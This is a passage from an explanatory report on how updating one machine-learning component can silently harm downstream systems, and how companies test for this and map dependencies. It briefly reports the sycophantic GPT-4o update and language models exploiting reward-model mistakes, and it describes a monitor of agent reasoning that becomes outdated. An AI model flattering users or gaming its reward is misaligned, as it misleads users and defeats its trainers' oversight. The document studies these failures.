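The bird's-eye scores reversed too. The new disparities were useful, but the detectors had failed to exploit them. This points to approximation or estimation error, though the check can't separate the two. The practical benefit was smaller than the reversal suggests. For Point-RCNN, the repaired system scored 34.20, just below the original system's 34.42 with u and the full training data. Only Frustum PointNet clearly improved on its original score.

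The tables have no error bars, and training the same detector twice can produce different scores. The drop of about one point for cars could be partly chance, although it appeared with both detectors and in both views. The drop of almost seven points for pedestrians is harder to attribute to chance, but it occurred with only one of the two detectors. The study is good evidence that a self-defeating improvement can occur in a realistic system, but it doesn't show how often updates have this effect.

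### What later experiments add

*Systematic Evaluation of Depth Backbones and Semantic Cues* (Ajadalu, 2026) reports a later test on KITTI that is similar but not a replication. Ajadalu estimated depth from a single camera with two models, NeWCRFs and Depth Anything V2, and trained Point-RCNN from scratch for each. The depth models were equally good by a coarse measure, with 38.6% and 38.7% of the estimated distances for cars within 40 m falling within 1.5 m of the truth. Yet 3D average precision for cars was 10.50 with NeWCRFs and 9.79 with Depth Anything V2. Ajadalu points out that the coarse measure uses the median depth in each box, so it misses blurred edges and errors in height, which matter a great deal for 3D overlap. The study supports the weaker claim that an upstream score can miss errors that affect the detector, because neither depth model scored meaningfully better than the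 other, and there are no error bars here either.

The effect is much larger in image generation. Many image generators consist of two models that engineers train one after the other. The first, a tokenizer, compresses images into sets of vectors and can turn the vectors back into images. The second, a generator, learns to produce new vectors. Yao, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, lengthened the vectors from 16 numbers to 64 and trained new generators on each version, with the same amount of training. The errors below measure how much the statistics of two sets of images differ, so lower is better.

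| Numbers per vector | Tokenizer's reconstruction error | Smaller generator's error | Larger generator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.43 | 21.20 | 8.80 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 31.90 | 11.20 |
| 64 | 0.18 | 45.81 | 16.51 |

The tokenizer's error fell by more than half, while the smaller generator's error more than doubled. This fits the definition of a self-defeating improvement, and the differences are so large and regular that chance is an unlikely explanation. The longer vectors preserve more of the image, so the generator did worse because they are harder for it to learn. Yao and colleagues note that in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, longer vectors produced better images once the model was much larger, but it took much more compute to train.

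They also found an upstream repair that takes less compute. They trained the tokenizer both to reconstruct images and to keep its vectors similar to the features of DINOv2, an existing vision model. With 32 numbers per vector, this raised the reconstruction error from 0.24 to 0.33 but cut the smaller generator's error from 31.90 to 19.93. Both errors were lower than with the original 16-number version.

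Other groups have run into the same conflict. *GigaTok* (2025) describes an earlier system, TiTok, whose best generator used the smallest of its tokenizers, and *DC-SAE* (2026) still calls the conflict common. But with the training method in *RecTok* (2025), generation kept improving as the vectors grew longer, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

The strongest theory since 2021 concerns *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give higher-scoring ones. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that accuracy alone does not make a reward model effective for training. Suppose a reward model scores the three most likely answers, listed from best to worst, at 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. It ranks them correctly,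 but the scores are so close that they barely push the language model towards the best answer. Another reward model scores the same answers at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. It ranks the last two in the wrong order, but it pushes the language model strongly towards the best answer.

Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the true quality of the answers by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the bound by 10. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. This second proof covers only a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

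Their experiments suggest that the result carries over to real language models. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model three times with each reward model, and used another reward model to stand in for human judgement. A perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.111 improved the answers significantly more slowly than reward models with variances of 0.314 to 0.630, even though those were only 59% to 66% accurate on the language model's own answers. Accuracy still matters over a longer run. Training with an inaccurate reward model stops helping sooner and can eventually make the answers worse, because the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The right choice also depends on how the reward model is used. If a developer uses it only to pick the best of several finished answers, a perfectly accurate one is always optimal.

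Something similar may apply to a base model that other teams fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pre-training can make a language model adapt less well, especially to tasks very different from the original one.

Language-model pipelines provide weaker evidence, because engineers often change one part without changing the others. In a case study in *RAGExplorer* (2026), a document-search pipeline answered 59% of questions correctly with a small embedding model and a small reranker (a model that reorders search results). With much larger versions of both, it answered 55% correctly, and many of its failures were on questions that the smaller setup had got right. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) tested prompt corrections in three language-model agents. Correcting the router, the module that caused the most failures, consistently made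 the agents worse, while correcting the module that rewrites queries helped. The paper's hypothesis is that later modules had adapted to the router's characteristic errors. Neither study retrained the downstream models, and retraining might have removed the losses.

Some methods for building such pipelines assume that a better model in one position never harms the others. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) makes this assumption in its analysis. It may be a reasonable approximation for many pipelines, but the tokenizer results show that one can't take it for granted.

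### Training the models together

If separate goals cause the harm, an obvious remedy is to train the models jointly toward a shared goal. The car detector's errors would then push the disparity model to be accurate at the distances where cars are. Joint training can also reduce approximation error, since the upstream model can learn to produce outputs that the downstream model can use.

Driving systems that learn perception and planning together can plan better even when their general perception scores fall. In *InsightDrive* (2025), adding a module that directs attention to the parts of a scene that affect driving cut the collision rate from 0.37 to 0.15, although the version without it had better perception scores. *DriveMamba* (2026) reports that enlarging one part of its network helped planning most and slightly reduced general perception performance, while detection of the closest objects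 in the car's path kept improving. A team that judged these changes only by general perception scores would have rejected both.

The main weakness of joint training is that the upstream model improves for the goals in the joint objective but can get worse for everything else. *Divide and Merge* (2025) found that a baseline driving system's object detection declined after a second training stage added more tasks. Learning motion separately from the other tasks prevented the decline. If a separate program also used the detections, for instance to log obstacles, the joint training would have harmed it even as the system met its own goals. If that program was undeclared, its needs could not have been included in the objective.

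Even known consumers can work best with different upstream models, which is why Wu and colleagues call joint training "not a panacea". In their experiment, u was more accurate far away and u′ was more accurate nearby. A joint objective would need weights for the car task and the pedestrian task, and if no available model is best at both distances, any choice of weights favours one detector over the other. Many teams can't train their models jointly, for instance because a cloud provider owns one of them. Models trained together may also depend on each other's quirks, so replacing only one of them later could do more damage than if they had been trained separately.

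Teams that can't train jointly can instead constrain the form of a model's output, as Wu and colleagues suggest, for example by calibrating scores or whitening vectors (rescaling them to a standard spread and removing correlations). They can also keep both versions of a model and give each consumer the one that works better for it. In the KITTI experiment, the best 3D result for cars came from u with Point-RCNN, at 39.91, and the best for pedestrians came from u′ with Frustum PointNet trained on nearby pedestrians, at 46.14. A vehicle that used both would have to run two disparity models on every pair of images.

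## Why do routine tests and monitoring miss the effect?

In the KITTI experiment, an engineer who looked only at the disparity model's own test would have approved the update. Most teams run more checks, such as tests of each consumer, error alerts and dashboards. These checks catch many faults, but they can all miss a change in a consumer's behaviour caused by an upstream update.

### The owner's test

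A ranking test of K's recalibration measured only the order of the scores, so it could not reveal that fewer messages would reach staff, no matter how many messages it used.

Even an extensive set of tests can miss a change that none of them measures. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model in its ChatGPT service, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review. Tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI launched the update. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout.

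The trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had also added such ratings to the training signal. A model trained to win approval tends to do well on a test of approval, much as u′ did well on a test of disparity error. The harm in this case reached users directly, not another component, but it shows that a careful owner can miss a property nobody chose to measure. The needs of a distant consumer often go unmeasured in the same way.

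### Stored inputs go out of date

Suppose K's owners test it every night on 2,000 labelled messages. To save time, they stored the vectors that E computed from the messages instead of the text. After the axis swap, K's accuracy on live messages falls to 10%, but it still scores 90% on the test because the test uses the old vectors, and it will keep passing until somebody replaces the file.

Storing the text would solve the problem for K if the test always ran the current version of E. A realistic test of R would have to run both E and K, which may belong to other teams. Tests of components further downstream have to include more of the system, which makes it more tempting to use a saved file instead.

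A monitor that compares live behaviour with a stored baseline has the same weakness. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposed framework for overseeing AI agents, includes such a monitor, which converts an agent's reasoning steps to vectors and compares them with a pattern from earlier, approved runs. If a provider replaces the agent's language model, the pattern describes a model that is no longer in use. The monitor may raise false alarms or, worse, create "a false sense of coverage". The framework would suspend the agent until its owners had built a new baseline. The argument shows that baselines can become outdated this way, but not how often.

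### Wrong outputs that look normal

Many monitoring tools track response times, error rates and whether each component is running. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, describe a company whose scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a different embedding model, while queries still used the old one. The average similarity between queries and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned the usual number of documents, and a language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text. The problem lasted nine days, until a user's complaint led to an investigation. In another pipeline, a rebuild changed how the vectors were scaled, and answer quality fell from 0.82 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody noticed for eleven days, because every health check passed.

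Format checks don't help much here. A rule that every score must lie between 0 and 1 accepts both 0.78 and 0.83, so it won't detect a shift from one to the other. A reply can also be valid and polite but discuss the wrong refund.

A more informative check compares what the old and new systems do with each request. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines behavioural drift as

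D = the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request,

where an outcome is a type of action, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the request to a person. After K's recalibration, R treats 250 of 10,000 messages differently, so D is 2.5%. Opposite changes can't cancel, as they could in a daily total. However, if a new summariser leads the reply model to write about processing times instead of apologising, both replies count as "answer" and D stays at zero. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the correctness of answers as well. A value above zero also isn't necessarily a fault, because some of the changed outcomes may be improvements.

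### A better average with new mistakes

Suppose an update raises the number of messages K classifies correctly from 9,000 to 9,200 out of 10,000. The update may have fixed 200 errors and introduced none, or fixed 900 and introduced 700. K's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, but a consumer that mostly handles the 700 newly misclassified messages is much worse off in the second.

A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The *negative flip rate* is the share of the old model's correct answers that become wrong. Yan and colleagues studied the problem in image models, and Xie and colleagues extended the work to language models in 2021. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), Sheng and Lu measured the rate for five updates of openly available language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.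 They ran the old and new versions on six sets of questions, which gave 30 comparisons. Accuracy rose in 29 of them, yet the negative flip rate ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%. The table shows five of the comparisons.

| Update | Test | Old version correct | Of these, now wrong | Negative flip rate | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | school mathematics (GSM8K) | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% | +3.1 |
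| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% | +2.1 |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | programming (HumanEval) | 86 | 17 | 19.8% | +6.1 |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 880 | 217 | 24.7% | +14.2 |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | harder mathematics (MATH) | 449 | 248 | 55.2% | +1.8 |

For Qwen, the 2.1-point gain on the 3,000 multiple-choice questions is a net increase of about 63 correct answers. About 428 answers changed from wrong to right, and 365 changed from right to wrong.

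The highest rates need some caution, because a model that often guesses gets many answers right by luck, and the next version won't repeat them. On a question with four options, replacing one random guesser with another would turn 75% of the correct answers wrong. The old Mistral model solved only 449 of up to 5,000 problems, so its 55.2% may partly reflect luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the flips in school mathematics, because the old Qwen model was right most of the time, but the rate there was also much lower. Each version answered each question only once, always choosing its most likely next word, so the study can't show how reliably the old version would have been right if the question were reworded.

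*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that any such regression can disrupt later processing, even when average performance improves. Sheng and Lu tested models in isolation, so their rates measure the new mistakes that would enter a pipeline. A downstream component might correct some of these mistakes or never use the affected answers.

Finding negative flips also requires the correct answers, which live traffic doesn't include. Sheng and Lu tried to predict flips from the new model's confidence, treating low confidence as a sign of risk. On MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had got right, this method ranked a flipped question as riskier than an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time. On all questions, which is what a monitor would face, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, not far above the 50% expected from a random ranking. Sending the 10% of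 questions that looked riskiest back to the old model clearly raised accuracy in only one of three trials.

### Small shifts look like chance

The owners of a consumer in a language-model pipeline expect some variation between runs, and a small effect from upstream can hide in it.

Suppose a reply passes a format check 90% of the time, and an update lowers this to 80%. If an engineer runs the same prompt five times after the update, all five replies will pass about a third of the time. Without the update, at least one of the five would fail 41% of the time. Detecting a smaller drop, from 90% to 88%, takes about 3,800 independent replies from each version, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of noticing a real drop. At 10,000 replies a day, that smaller drop would mean 200 extra failures daily.

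For *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to several versions of Anthropic's Claude models, ran each prompt three to five times, and inspected the outputs by hand. Code for databases and logins stayed stable across versions, but outputs for tasks with a strict format changed more. For example, one version wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Some prompts passed every check on one run and failed on the next. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next day. They took this as a sign of a silent change by the provider, but with so few runs, ordinary variation explains it just as well. They acknowledge in general that an outsider can't easily distinguish new model parameters from a changed safety policy, a different serving system or chance.

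More runs would help, but one developer of coding agents told Lyu, Williams and colleagues in an interview that running such tests after every code change would be prohibitively expensive.

### Effects that arrive late

Engineers usually watch a system most closely just after an update. OpenAI monitored the GPT-4o update after its rollout and saw within two days that something was wrong. Two days of monitoring F would have revealed nothing, because F retrains only weekly. By the time F's forecast has settled, K's owners may be working on their next release, and nobody has a reason to connect a staffing problem with last month's recalibration.

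Even an immediate effect can persist for weeks. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 January 2026 the company reduced GPT-5.2's reasoning time in two settings and, by mistake, in a third, "Extended". It restored the Extended setting on 4 February, 25 days later. This was a configuration error, not a learning update, and OpenAI doesn't state when it noticed. But the model still produced answers at that setting, so no crash revealed the mistake.

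### When an outside provider makes the update

If R's owners notice a change, they can ask K's owners about it. But a company that uses a provider's model over the internet may not know that the model was updated. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common programming mistakes with language models, distinguishes aliases from snapshots. The provider can point an alias, such as "gpt-4o", to newer versions, while a snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", is meant to stay fixed. Code that uses an alias can therefore start to behave differently without any edit.

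Such updates are routine. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the alias "chat-latest" moved to a new snapshot on 24 June 2026. A month earlier, the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and in its API, without changing the name, to make answers easier to read, with fewer bullet points. A program that identifies the steps in an answer by their bullet points might then miss some. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that regressions after a provider's update go undetected until users complain, and recommends fixed versions where available.

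Cesarano and Monperrus argue that model services lack the versioning that makes software packages manageable. A package manager can record the exact version of every dependency in a *lockfile*, and published versions don't change, so engineers can rebuild last year's system. No such file records which prompt, model and safety filter a company tested together. If an update causes problems, the company can restore its own prompt and filter, but only the provider can restore the old model.

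Snapshots let a company select a model version, so the claim that no version selector exists goes too far. But a snapshot offers less protection than a fixed package version. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, reports that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, whereas a library can work unchanged for years. A company that relies on snapshots therefore postpones the update, then has to make it on the provider's schedule. One user question may pass through separate model calls for a safety check, classification, query rewriting, answering and formatting, and the company has to retest each of them.

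A snapshot also doesn't keep everything around the model constant. Cesarano and Monperrus note that compressing a model's parameters to lower precision, or changing the software that runs it, can alter its outputs while its name stays the same. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Anthropic described three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 while its interface stayed the same. One sent up to 16% of requests to the wrong place. A customer would have had trouble distinguishing these bugs from learning updates.

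*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of how developers experience such changes. Between February and May 2026, the researchers interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build AI agents for software engineering, for 60 to 75 minutes each. They sorted the transcripts into themes and sent a draft to 15 interviewees, eight of whom replied and agreed with the findings. They then surveyed 80 other builders.

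Interviewees said that providers' model updates had changed an agent's performance even though its developers hadn't changed its code, prompts or tools. One said that "a model-version change may cause the whole system to regress or improve". Lyu and colleagues call this "change nothing, change everything", adapting Sculley and colleagues' principle that changing anything changes everything. A better model could also cause trouble because teams had written rules and fallbacks to compensate for a weaker one. Another interviewee said that these became "shackles" once the model improved. The problem resembles a correction cascade, in which a component that corrects a model's errors depends on those errors continuing.

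The study reports that 18 of the 20 interviewees lacked a trustworthy way to judge their agents' output, but it doesn't report how many raised provider updates. Fifteen worked at large technology companies, and the researchers relied on the interviewees' accounts without measuring any systems. The interviews are good evidence that experienced builders run into the problem, but not of how often it occurs or how much damage it does.

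### What incident records show

Paul and Nandy's two search failures come from a collection of 150 incidents. They took 97 from public reports and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company records. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or trigger an alert to on-call engineers. Paul and Nandy excluded incidents with outside causes, such as cloud outages, unless the system's design had made them worse. Two researchers then sorted the incidents into 23 types of failure.

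Of the incidents collected, 51% involved silent degradation, where outputs were wrong but passed all health checks. Detecting a silent failure took 4.2 days on average, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. The true gap may be larger, because the collection couldn't include failures that nobody noticed or whose cause nobody found, and silent failures are the most likely to go unnoticed or unexplained.

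The collection has no category for updates and no count of the incidents they caused. The closest type is search indexes that went stale after a model update or a data refresh. These make up 10.7% of the collection, or 16 incidents, but Paul and Nandy don't separate the two causes. Changes in output format account for another 5.3%, and some of these may have followed updates. The collection also includes no count of updates that caused no trouble, so one can't calculate the risk of an update from these figures.

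Outsiders can check only part of the work. Paul and Nandy say they are releasing the list of failure types and the scripts for their experiments, but don't mention releasing the incident reports. A reader could search the public trackers for the 97 open-source cases, but can't check the 53 company cases, which come from a small number of organisations. At least one of the causes they describe can't be right as written. They report that a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programs and then failed an equality test, but those are the same number in the standard 64-bit format that both programming languages use. The similarity of 0.41 in the search failure is also surprisingly high, since vectors from two unrelated models should have a similarity close to zero. The collection is useful as a list of what can go wrong, but its percentages are rough.

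Official accounts that trace harm in one component to a learning update in another are hard to find. The closest is a short entry in OpenAI's release notes for 6 June 2025. Less than a week earlier, OpenAI had released a new snapshot of its o4-mini model to improve the length of responses. It withdrew the snapshot after its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. A change meant to affect length had altered the output of a separate flagging system. OpenAI doesn't say whether the snapshot wrote more objectionable text or set off false alarms, perhaps because its style was different. Monitoring caught the change because OpenAI was already counting the flags and controlled both the model and the monitor.

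### What end-to-end tests catch

Many of these gaps come from testing components separately. An *end-to-end test*, which gives the whole system a realistic input and judges the final result, would catch many of the problems. A few dozen test messages would reveal the axis swap, and a modest set of questions with known answers would have shown the drop from 0.82 to 0.59 on the first day. Such a test also avoids stale stored inputs because it runs the current version of every component.

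Checking the content passed between components can also help. In Paul and Nandy's experiments on a six-component system, such checks caught 73% of deliberately introduced silent failures. One check required the average similarity of retrieved documents to exceed 0.62. But that threshold depends on the embedding model, just as R's 0.80 depends on K. A harmless update that lowers all similarities would set off the check, and one that raises them could stop it from catching failures.

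End-to-end tests cover rare inputs poorly. Suppose one message in 2,000 contains a legal threat, so the company receives about five a day. A test set of 1,000 random messages has a 61% chance of containing none. Engineers can add examples by hand, but only of the rare cases they have thought of.

The tests also cover only the end points somebody knows about. A test that follows a message from E to a staff member's desk does not check dashboard D. If it runs only on the day of the update, it also misses the later change in F.

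When an end-to-end test does fail, it often doesn't show the cause. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* makes this point about audits of whole applications, which can observe outcomes but not how they came about. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a document-search system whose answers get worse during two weeks in which its operators rebuilt the index with a new embedding model, tightened a safety filter and edited the prompt. Any one of these changes or any combination of them could be responsible, which makes seven possibilities. Unless the system recorded which versions produced each answer, the team can't sort the bad answers by version to narrow down the cause. The team could undo all three changes, but that would also loosen the safety filter, which somebody may have tightened for a good reason.

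## How do you map what depends on a model?

An end-to-end test covers only the end points that somebody knows about, so engineers need a dependency map showing everything an update could reach before they can test the update properly. The map is easy to draw for the mail system, which has six components and five connections. In a large company nobody knows all the connections, so engineers have to assemble the map from records that many teams keep for other reasons.

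### Five kinds of edge

An edge from A to B means that a change in A could alter B's behaviour. The edge can carry parameters or a training dataset, as well as a score or text. Evidence for different edges is found in different places.

| Edge | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Output read at run time | K reads E's vectors, and D reads K's scores from a log | manifests, call traces, access logs |
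| Output used as training data or labels | F retrains on R's counts | data-lineage records, training configurations |
| Shared parameters or data | K and the summariser run on one base model | model inventories, manifests |
| Derivation by fine-tuning | the company fine-tunes its reply model from a public base model | version registries, AI bills of materials |
| Feedback through users | customers who get an automatic reply write again | experiments on users, staff knowledge |

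A *manifest* is a file that lists what a program needs to run. Software can read manifests automatically and in large numbers. Starting from 48 open-source projects used in AI systems, Cesarano and Monperrus found 4,664 packages in the manifests, and 11,508 once they followed the packages' own dependencies. But a manifest lists only what developers declared, which is usually code rather than data. Sculley and colleagues point out that compilers can identify code dependencies, while few comparable tools exist for data, so long chains of data dependencies build up easily.

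Records of actual use fill part of this gap. A *call trace* lists each component that handled a single request. An *access log* records who read a file or called a service. D appears in the access log for K's score file, though not in any manifest that K's owners would think to read.

To trace training data, engineers need *data-lineage records*, which list the tables and files that each job read and wrote. These records would connect R's table of daily counts to F's weekly training job.

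A *model inventory* lists the models a company runs, with their owners, versions and base models. It shows that K and the summariser share a base, so the base gets its own node, with an edge to each of them. An edge directly from K to the summariser would be wrong, because retraining K's adapter doesn't change the summariser. A shared dataset needs its own node for the same reason.

A *version registry* stores successive versions of models and, ideally, what each one came from. A model can have several parents. A student model's parents are its teacher and the dataset used for distillation, and a model made by averaging the parameters of several others has all of them as parents. Engineers have to record these parents during training. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that repeating a training run gives different parameters, so nobody can confirm a model's origins by rebuilding it. *Multi-Level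 Co-Versioning*, a design guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends tracking the data, code and settings that produced each model, as well as the model's place in the running system. It also warns that capturing every dependency is difficult when a system is complex and changes often.

An *AI bill of materials* is a structured list of what went into an AI product. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, these lists describe individual products but don't connect them. You can join two lists into a map only if both identify a shared base model in the same way. This is difficult because a compressed copy of a model often keeps the original's name.

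Feedback through users leaves the least evidence. If the company saves customers' ratings and trains on them, the lineage records will show the link. But no log records that a customer wrote again because the first reply was automatic. The company could test for this by giving the new version of the model to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two halves do next. Otherwise, someone who knows the business has to add the dependency to the map by hand.

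### How Meta and Netflix build their maps

Meta runs one of the largest documented lineage systems. The company built it to control where personal data goes, and it covers millions of *data assets*, such as tables, web endpoints and AI models (Meta, 2025). Just listing and labelling these assets took several years. By June 2026 the system's lineage graph had grown to billions of edges, according to *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, a talk by two Meta engineers (Jha and Aydin, 2026).

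Meta explains the system by following one piece of data. Users of Facebook Dating can enter their religion, which Meta may not use to personalise its other products, so engineers have to find every place the information goes. They combine several methods:

- In web code, one program reads the code without running it and works out where the value could go. It also reports some false connections, through code that never runs.
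- For a sample of live requests, another program compares the data that came in with the data that went out. If a user enters "Buddhist" and a log entry contains "Buddhist", the connection is almost certain. If a user enters two religions and the log stores only the number 2, nothing matches, and a person has to review the pair.
- In the data warehouse, Meta analyses the database queries that each job ran, down to individual columns.
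- For AI models, it reads the training configuration, which names the input dataset, the features and the resulting model. It also collects signals while the models train and run.

The matching method would be of little use for most models. For example, K's score of 0.83 shares no words with the refund message it was based on, so the method would leave that connection uncertain. Maps of models therefore rely more on configurations and on software that records each read and write.

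Meta first asked each system's team to report its data flows, and progress was slow. It sped up after Meta built data-flow recording into shared code libraries that those teams could adopt.

Netflix built its Model Lifecycle Graph specifically for machine learning. The necessary facts were spread over separate systems for models, input features, datasets, training pipelines, experiments and staff (Netflix, 2026). When something changes in one of these systems, that system sends a short notice to a central service, which requests the full details and stores them in a common format.

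Background jobs add dependency edges that no single system records. In Netflix's example, the model registry records which training run produced version 5 of a ranking model, but not which experiments use it. The training system records that the run was for group 2 of experiment 12345, and the experiment system records that this experiment compares version 5 with version 4. The job combines these records to link the model to the experiment. Engineers can then run one query to see which users might be seeing the model's output, where they previously had to check three systems by hand. They can also list every model that uses a given feature and the teams that own those models. Netflix presents this as a way to find the models that a change will affect, although the query returns every model the change could reach, without measuring whether it affects them.

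InfoQ's *Netflix Introduces ‘Model Lifecycle Graph’ to Scale Enterprise Machine Learning* (2026) points to similar graphs elsewhere, including LinkedIn's DataHub. Maps on this scale are therefore feasible, but their completeness is unknown. Meta says it measures coverage but gives no figure, and Netflix gives none either. Netflix concedes that its graph becomes less useful when a source system fails to send a notice or when ownership details go out of date. To help engineers judge how far to rely on it, the graph shows when each entry was last updated.

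### Searching the map

Once the map exists, a simple search finds the reachable set:

1. Record the updated component and put it on a list.
2. Take the first component off the list and follow every edge that leaves it.
3. Whenever an edge leads to a component not yet recorded, record that component and add it to the end of the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

Everything recorded, apart from the starting component, belongs to the reachable set. Here is the search for an update to the embedding model, E:

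| Taken off the list | Its edges lead to | Newly recorded | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | S, K | S, K | S, K |
| S | nothing | – | K |
| K | R, D | R, D | R, D |
| R | F | F | D, F |
| D | nothing | – | F |
| F | nothing | – | empty |

E reaches all five other components. If the company updates K instead, the search first finds R and the dashboard D, then reaches the forecaster F through R. But K's owners don't know about the dashboard, so their map has no edge from K to D, and the same search on it returns only R and F.

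The search takes each component off the list once and follows each edge once, so its running time grows with the number of components plus the number of edges. A search from E takes 6 + 5 = 11 steps. A map with a million components and ten million edges needs about 11 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Following the edges backwards is just as fast and finds the possible causes of a fault. If D's figures look wrong, the backward search leads to K and then E.

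The search still ends if the graph has loops, because it never adds a component twice, but loops can make the result less useful. Suppose the company adds an edge from R to E because customers who get an automatic reply write again and E processes their new messages. An update to K now reaches every other component and leads back to K. This result is correct, but it doesn't help the testers decide where to start.

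Labelling each edge with its type allows narrower searches. A search from K that follows only outputs read at run time finds R and D, the two components that could change the same day K is updated. Including the training edge adds F, which could change at its next weekly retraining.

Finer edges also help rule out components that a change can't affect. Suppose K writes a short reason beside each score, and only D displays it. Rewording the reasons can't affect R, but a map that shows K as a single node, without separate outputs, would still include R. Meta avoids this problem for tables by recording individual database columns. Customers of an outside service may not be able to draw finer edges. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* gives the example of a content-moderation service, which looks like one component to an outsider but consists of a model, filters and review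 queues.

Meta's tool stops at connections with weak evidence, and a developer or an automated rule decides which ones to keep. Excluding an asset also excludes everything downstream of it. This saves a lot of work, but a wrong exclusion can hide a whole branch, so Meta adds separate privacy controls as a safeguard.

### Making consumers declare themselves

Sculley and colleagues argue that undeclared consumers are hard to detect unless the system has barriers such as access restrictions or strict service agreements. Without barriers, engineers working to a deadline will use the most convenient signal. The department that built D probably found K's scores in a log and read them.

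K's owners could close the log and provide the scores through a service that requires a credential, which each consumer gets by registering its name, owner and purpose. D has no credential, so its next refresh fails with an error. When its department asks what happened, K's owners learn of the dependency and can add the missing edge. They could avoid most of the disruption by checking who has read the log and contacting them before the change.

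This works only if each consumer has its own credential. If a whole department shares one, the access log identifies the department but not the dashboard. Even with separate credentials, the log shows only direct readers. If somebody copies D's weekly figures into a spreadsheet and plans staffing from it, the spreadsheet remains an undeclared consumer of D.

Google's system for predicting ad clicks, which McMahan, Holt and colleagues describe in *Ad Click Prediction*, automates part of the work. The platforms that train its models report the input signals they use to a central index, so model owners don't have to remember to register. When engineers want to retire a signal, they can quickly find all its consumers and track their move to a replacement. They can also alert those consumers when a better version of a signal appears. The index depends on platforms that report to it, so a dashboard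 like D, which trains nothing, would probably not appear there.

### Connections that the logs miss

A log can show only the connections that requests used while it was recording. Suppose the company later adds a legal-risk model, L, which reads K's score only for messages that contain a legal threat, or five of each day's 10,000 messages. If the company traces a random 1% of requests, it will catch a call to L about once every 20 days. The chance of catching none is 70% in a week and 22% in a month. Meta's comparison of live data also uses a sample, so it can miss rare connections too.

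L would appear in a complete access log within a day or two. A program that reads K's scores once a year for an audit might not appear unless the log covered a full year. Reading the code helps here, because the branch that calls L is in the code whether or not it ran last week. But the code may also contain branches that will never run, so using both methods gives a better map than either one alone.

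Agents make dependencies harder to map because they can choose their tools during a task. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* warns that an agent might search for a service and select one its developers never listed, so the chain of components differs from one request to the next. Past traces show only the agent's earlier choices, so the company can instead draw an edge for every tool the agent has permission to use, as long as it blocks all others.

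### Where the map stops at a company's edge

The credential that exposed D works because one company controls both ends of the connection, but many chains cross several companies. Hopkins and colleagues describe a hiring tool that uses predictions of candidates' quality. Those predictions depend on a text-extraction tool, which depends on a program that recognises text in scanned documents. The hiring tool's developer knows its direct supplier and perhaps that supplier's supplier. If the text-recognition program changes, its owner may not know that the hiring tool exists.

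Hopkins and colleagues call interactions that a developer can't see *hidden interactions*. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on a purchased dataset without knowing that the base model was trained on some of the same data. The fine-tuned model may be overconfident on the shared data, and the developer has no reason to check for this. A later change to that data would also affect the model through two paths, and the developer's map shows at most one of them.

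They also claim that AI components "do not mix modularly", meaning that one can't easily tell from a fine-tuned model which base model and data went into it. They formally define a system as non-modular if two different sets of components could produce the same final behaviour. That definition is too broad to distinguish trained models from other software. For example, doubling a number and then tripling it gives the same result as tripling and then doubling it, yet the two steps are easy to separate. The informal claim is more useful for mapping. Customers can rarely work out what a model was built from by studying it, so they need the supplier's records.

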